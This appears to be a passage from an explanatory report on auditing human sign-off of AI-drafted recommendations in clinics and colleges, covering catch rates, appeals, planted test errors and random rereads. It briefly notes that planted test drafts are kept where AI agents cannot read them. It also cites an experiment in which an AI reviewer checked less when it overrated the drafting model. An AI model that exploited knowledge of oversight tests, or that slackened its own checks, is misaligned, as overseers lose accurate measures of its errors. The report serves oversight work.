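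Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. Over 10,000 recommendations, that is a difference of 960 reviews, or 48 hours at three minutes each.

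### What a 95 per cent approval rate can mean

Two doctors can have the same approval rate but catch very different numbers of errors. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 recommendations wrong, and each doctor approves 950 of them. One reads everything and rejects exactly the 50 wrong ones. The other rejects 50 at random, which stops only about two or three of the wrong ones.

An auditor who knows the system's error rate can learn more. A reviewer cannot catch more errors than the number of drafts she overrides, so

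catch rate ≤ override rate / error rate

If 5 per cent of the AI's drafts are wrong and a doctor changes 1 per cent of all drafts, she catches at most one error in five. A high override rate (the share of drafts a reviewer changes) does not prove that she catches errors, because she may be changing correct drafts. Comparing reviewers' rates is fair only if they receive similar cases, which the software can arrange by assigning drafts at random. The rate is also a poor target, because an advisor required to change 5 per cent of drafts could meet it with trivial edits to punctuation.

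*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how a careful reviewer can have an approval rate of 100 per cent. In the experiment, an AI reviewer checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing. The AI model that wrote them made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so there was probably nothing to correct. When the reviewer overrated the drafter, it checked less, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of briefs instead of none. No human reviewers took part, but the result suggests logging what a reviewer opens as well as what she approves, because a doctor who never opens a laboratory result can't have checked its date.

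### Adding up approval and appeal

Take 10,000 recommendations, of which 5 per cent, or 500, are wrong. Reviewers catch 40 per cent of the errors and miss 300. One in ten of the people affected appeals, and 80 per cent of those 30 appeals succeed. Appeals therefore correct 24 errors and leave 276. In general, the number left is

N × e × (1 − c) × (1 − a × w)

N is the number of recommendations, e is the share that are wrong, and c is the catch rate. Of the people with a missed error, a is the share who appeal, and w is the share of their appeals that succeed.

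| What changes | Errors missed at sign-off | Corrected on appeal | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 24 | 276 |
| Appeals always succeed (w = 100%) | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| Appeal rate rises from 10% to 30% | 300 | 72 | 228 |
| Catch rate rises from 40% to 60% | 200 | 16 | 184 |
| Both rates rise by 20 points | 200 | 48 | 152 |

Raising the catch rate by 20 points removes 92 errors, while raising the appeal rate by the same amount removes 48. As long as the appeal rate is no higher than the catch rate, an extra point on the catch rate removes at least as many errors as an extra point on the appeal rate. Catching an error also prevents the harm, whereas a successful appeal comes after the person has lived with the wrong decision for a while. Making appeals fairer has little effect when so few people appeal.

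The comparison may reverse when time is counted. If reaching the higher catch rate takes one extra minute per draft, it adds 167 hours, or about 1.8 hours for each error removed. The higher appeal rate brings 60 more appeals from people with wrong recommendations. At 45 minutes each, these take 45 hours, or less than an hour per error removed. But making appeals easier will also attract people whose recommendations were sound. If more than about 56 of them appeal, better checking at sign-off takes less time per error.

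People who appeal sound recommendations and lose also lower the overturn rate. If 48 people do this, the institution sees 24 successes in 78 appeals, a rate of 31 per cent. But w in the formula is still 80 per cent, so an institution can't use its overturn rate for w.

The formula leaves out harmful edits. If reviewers spoil 1 per cent of the 9,500 sound drafts, they create 95 new errors. Assuming people appeal against these at the same rate as other errors, 363 errors remain instead of 276. The harmful edits therefore add more than three times as many errors as appeals correct.

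Catching an error may not get rid of it if the agents continue working after a rejection. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 medical cases step by step through several AI systems, including a multi-agent one, and tried different kinds of feedback on 150 of the systems' first errors. A bare instruction to reconsider resolved 24.8 per cent of the errors, and a detailed correction that gave the problem, the right action and the reason resolved 73.6 per cent. But a new potentially unsafe decision followed within two steps after 30.2 per cent of the detailed corrections, compared with 19.7 per cent of the bare instructions.

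A clinic should count an error as caught only after someone has checked what the agents produced next. Checking only the final answer isn't enough either, because in the hospital cases where a system reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2 per cent of the runs included an earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. These were replays of old or published cases, and the harm was potential.

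### Planting errors safely

Measuring how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations requires planting errors, but a test that lets a wrong dose reach a patient would be indefensible. The safest version plants the errors in old, closed cases and shows them to doctors on the normal sign-off screen. This test is less realistic if doctors recognise the cases or know that their decisions won't affect a patient.

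A live test needs more protection. At the warfarin practice, a pharmacist who doesn't review drafts could write the deliberately wrong ones. The software would give each one a mark that reviewers can't see and block it from reaching the patient, the pharmacy or the permanent record. As soon as a doctor signs or rejects the draft, the screen would show that it was a test and display the real recommendation for her to review as usual. The practice should try the block on an imaginary patient first, leave out urgent cases, and store the planted drafts where no AI agent can read them later.

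Reviewers should know that the practice tests them by planting errors in drafts, but not when. They should also know that it won't discipline them for a single missed error, or they will look for tests instead of thinking about patients. The planted errors should include missing questions as well as wrong numbers. The practice should record how reviewers change a random set of sound drafts, to measure harmful edits.

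Planted errors should be rare, because frequent ones would make reviewers more alert than usual. A service that handles 200 drafts a day and plants an error in one of every 100 needs 25 working days to plant 50. If reviewers catch 30 of the 50, the catch rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 46 to 72 per cent. If they catch 120 of 200, the interval narrows to 53 to 67 per cent. Fifty errors are enough to assess the service but too few to rank its doctors. If five doctors share the 50 and one catches six of her ten, her interval runs from about 31 to 83 per cent.

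Even a precise result may be too favourable, because planted errors can be easier to spot than the agents' own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a measure for software security that also works here. It divides the reviewers' miss rate on the agents' own errors by their miss rate on independently planted ones. Suppose the practice's doctors miss 40 per cent of the planted errors, and a later audit shows they missed 60 per cent of the agents' own. The ratio is 1.5, and the practice should use a catch rate of 40 per cent in the formula, not the 60 per cent measured on planted errors. A ratio above 1 suggests that reviewers tend to miss the same errors as the agents, perhaps because they read the agents' reasoning before forming their own view.

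### Rereading cases that nobody contested

To find the agents' own errors, a second reader has to review a random sample of cases, including those that nobody appealed. Like Ruth Hayes, the second reader should write down an answer before opening the decision record. She also shouldn't know whether anyone has complained. If she disagrees with the decision, a third person who doesn't know which answer came from whom can settle the disagreement.

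In the worked example, about 270 wrong decisions remain among roughly 9,900 that nobody appealed. A random sample of 300 would contain about eight of them, giving an estimated error rate of 2.7 per cent, with an interval of about 1.4 to 5.2 per cent, or between 140 and 520 wrong decisions. The estimate is rough, but appeals alone would have revealed only 24 wrong decisions. An institution can sample more heavily where mistakes are dangerous if it weights the results to represent all cases. Chen and colleagues reduced the work by having a language model score every decision and clinicians score a weighted random sample to correct the model's rates. The model's scores differed most from the clinicians' on potential harm, so clinicians still need to score a sample.

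The file may also lack a fact that matters, as Daniel's did, so the college should phone some of the students in the sample and ask, "Was there anything about that term we didn't know?"

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of this kind on real care at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinicians there wrote their notes and could then ask GPT-4o, a single model, for advice. From three months of use, the researchers drew a random sample of 1,500 visits, enough to estimate the rate of a problem affecting 2 per cent of visits to within about one percentage point. Physicians trained for half a day, scored 30 practice records against an agreed standard, and then assessed 1,469 visits.

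They found harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8 per cent). In 48 of these (42 per cent), the clinician didn't act on it, and in the other 67 at least part of it reached the final notes. Treating the 42 per cent as a catch rate may overstate how closely the clinicians checked the advice. They made no changes in response to the AI in 62 per cent of all visits, so they may have ignored some of the harmful advice simply because they ignored most advice. In 362 visits, the AI gave helpful guidance about a risk and the clinician didn't act on it.

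An overall rate can hide differences between age groups. Clinicians avoided the harmful advice in 31 of 56 cases (55 per cent) among patients aged 18 to 39, but in only 2 of 15 (13 per cent) among those aged 40 to 59. With so few cases and several groups to compare, this difference could be due to chance, which is a reason to sample more patients in their forties and fifties before drawing a conclusion.

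The assessors' ratings also needed checking. One assessor accounted for 10 of the 37 cases rated as major safety concerns, and a later audit found that many of the 37 were matters of judgement. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice. The researchers don't describe the assessors as blind to what the AI and the clinician had written, and the questions required the assessors to compare the two.

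Random rereading also protects against faults in automatic flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on food benefits in the United States. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of detectable errors instead of 80, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it when staff also carried out ordinary reviews of other cases.

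An institution that wants to stop reviewing a kind of draft needs to calculate how many error-free audits would show that errors are rare enough. If a share q of drafts is wrong, the chance that n random audits find no errors is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/q. To support a claim that fewer than 1 per cent of blood test reminders are wrong, the practice would need about 300 audits with no errors. The 140 clean briefs in *Counting the Bandages* show only that the error rate is probably below 2.1 per cent.

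### Comparing people, AI and the two together

To find out whether AI with human review works better than the process it replaced, the institution needs to compare three sets of answers: the reviewer's without AI, the AI's without a reviewer, and the reviewer's with AI. It can collect the AI's answers without risk through what *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls silent deployment, in which the system runs on current cases but nobody sees or uses its output. It can collect the other two sets by randomly assigning cases to reviewers with and without the system. Raters should then judge all the answers without knowing which set each came from.

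*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. People with AI outperformed people alone in 85 per cent of the studies. On average, though, they did slightly worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, especially when the task was to make a decision.

Combining humans and AI may work better for writing. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* tested explanations of end-of-life care in one hospital's intensive care unit, using invented scenarios. Health professionals gave a medical validity score of at least 4 to an estimated 85 per cent of the AI drafts that physicians had revised, compared with 65 per cent of explanations by physicians alone and 53 per cent of those by AI alone. Sign-off could therefore improve a practice's messages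 to patients but not its doses, so the practice should measure the two separately.

None of these scores measures whether patients get better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task and seldom measured what happened to patients. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a trial that did follow patients, run in Kenya after the audit there. Among 9,691 patients, the AI tool made no significant difference to how often treatment had failed by 14 days. The practice should likewise count bleeds and clots, and the college should count students who pass and graduate, though a single site may need years of data to detect a difference.

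### When the results should change something

Measurements protect people only if someone has decided beforehand how to respond to bad results. Sebin and Karaman Sebin offer a five-stage template for health care that runs from the data, through the AI's behaviour and the clinician's response, to the effect on services and patients. Each stage has indicators, people responsible, a threshold for action and possible responses. For the clinician's response, the indicators include how often staff agree with wrong advice, how often they override the system and how long they take to verify its output. If staff rely on the system unsafely, the hospital redesigns the work, restricts the system and tests again. Nobody has yet validated the template, and each institution has to set its own thresholds.

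The warfarin practice could start with rules like these, in which the numbers are only examples.

| Result | First response |
|---|---|
| The catch rate is below 70% and falls as the day goes on | Give each doctor fewer cases, then plant another 50 errors |
| Most missed errors involve new antibiotics | Narrow the system, so that those cases go to a doctor without a proposed dose |
| Harmful edits outnumber corrections | Find out what the doctors are changing, and separate edits to wording from edits to the dose |
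| Three appeals in a month succeed because of the same missing fact | Add the fact to the checklist and reread earlier cases that lacked it |
| Reviewers miss clearly more errors in one group of patients | Add a second reader for that group until the gap closes |
| More decisions are wrong than when doctors worked without AI, or one missed error causes serious harm | Suspend the system and review recent cases |

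The rules also have to cover unclear results. If doctors catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their rate of 60 per cent is below the 70 per cent standard, but the confidence interval reaches 72 per cent, so they may still meet it. Waiting for certainty would leave patients exposed to missed errors. The practice could reduce the caseload immediately, since that is inexpensive and easy to reverse, and collect more evidence before it narrows or abandons the system.

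The practice should also check whether caseload is causing the low catch rate. It could give a random half of its doctors fewer cases for a month. If their catch rate rises no more than the other doctors', the practice has to look for another cause, perhaps the screen or facts missing from the record.

People outside the team that runs the system should also be able to act on these rules. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* treats rising complaints and repeated patterns of overrides as warning signs that should lead to a review, and proposes measuring the share of AI deployments that a named outsider can send for review. It also advises institutions to secure the contractual right to pause a supplier's system or return to an earlier version. Without that right, a medical practice could discover that the latest update had doubled the system's errors and still have to wait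 for the supplier to agree to either step.

A small practice won't reach 50 planted errors a month or 300 rereads a year. It can pool its tests with neighbouring practices that use the same system, as long as each practice also reads some of its own cases. Pooled results won't show a problem at a single practice, such as blood tests that arrive late.
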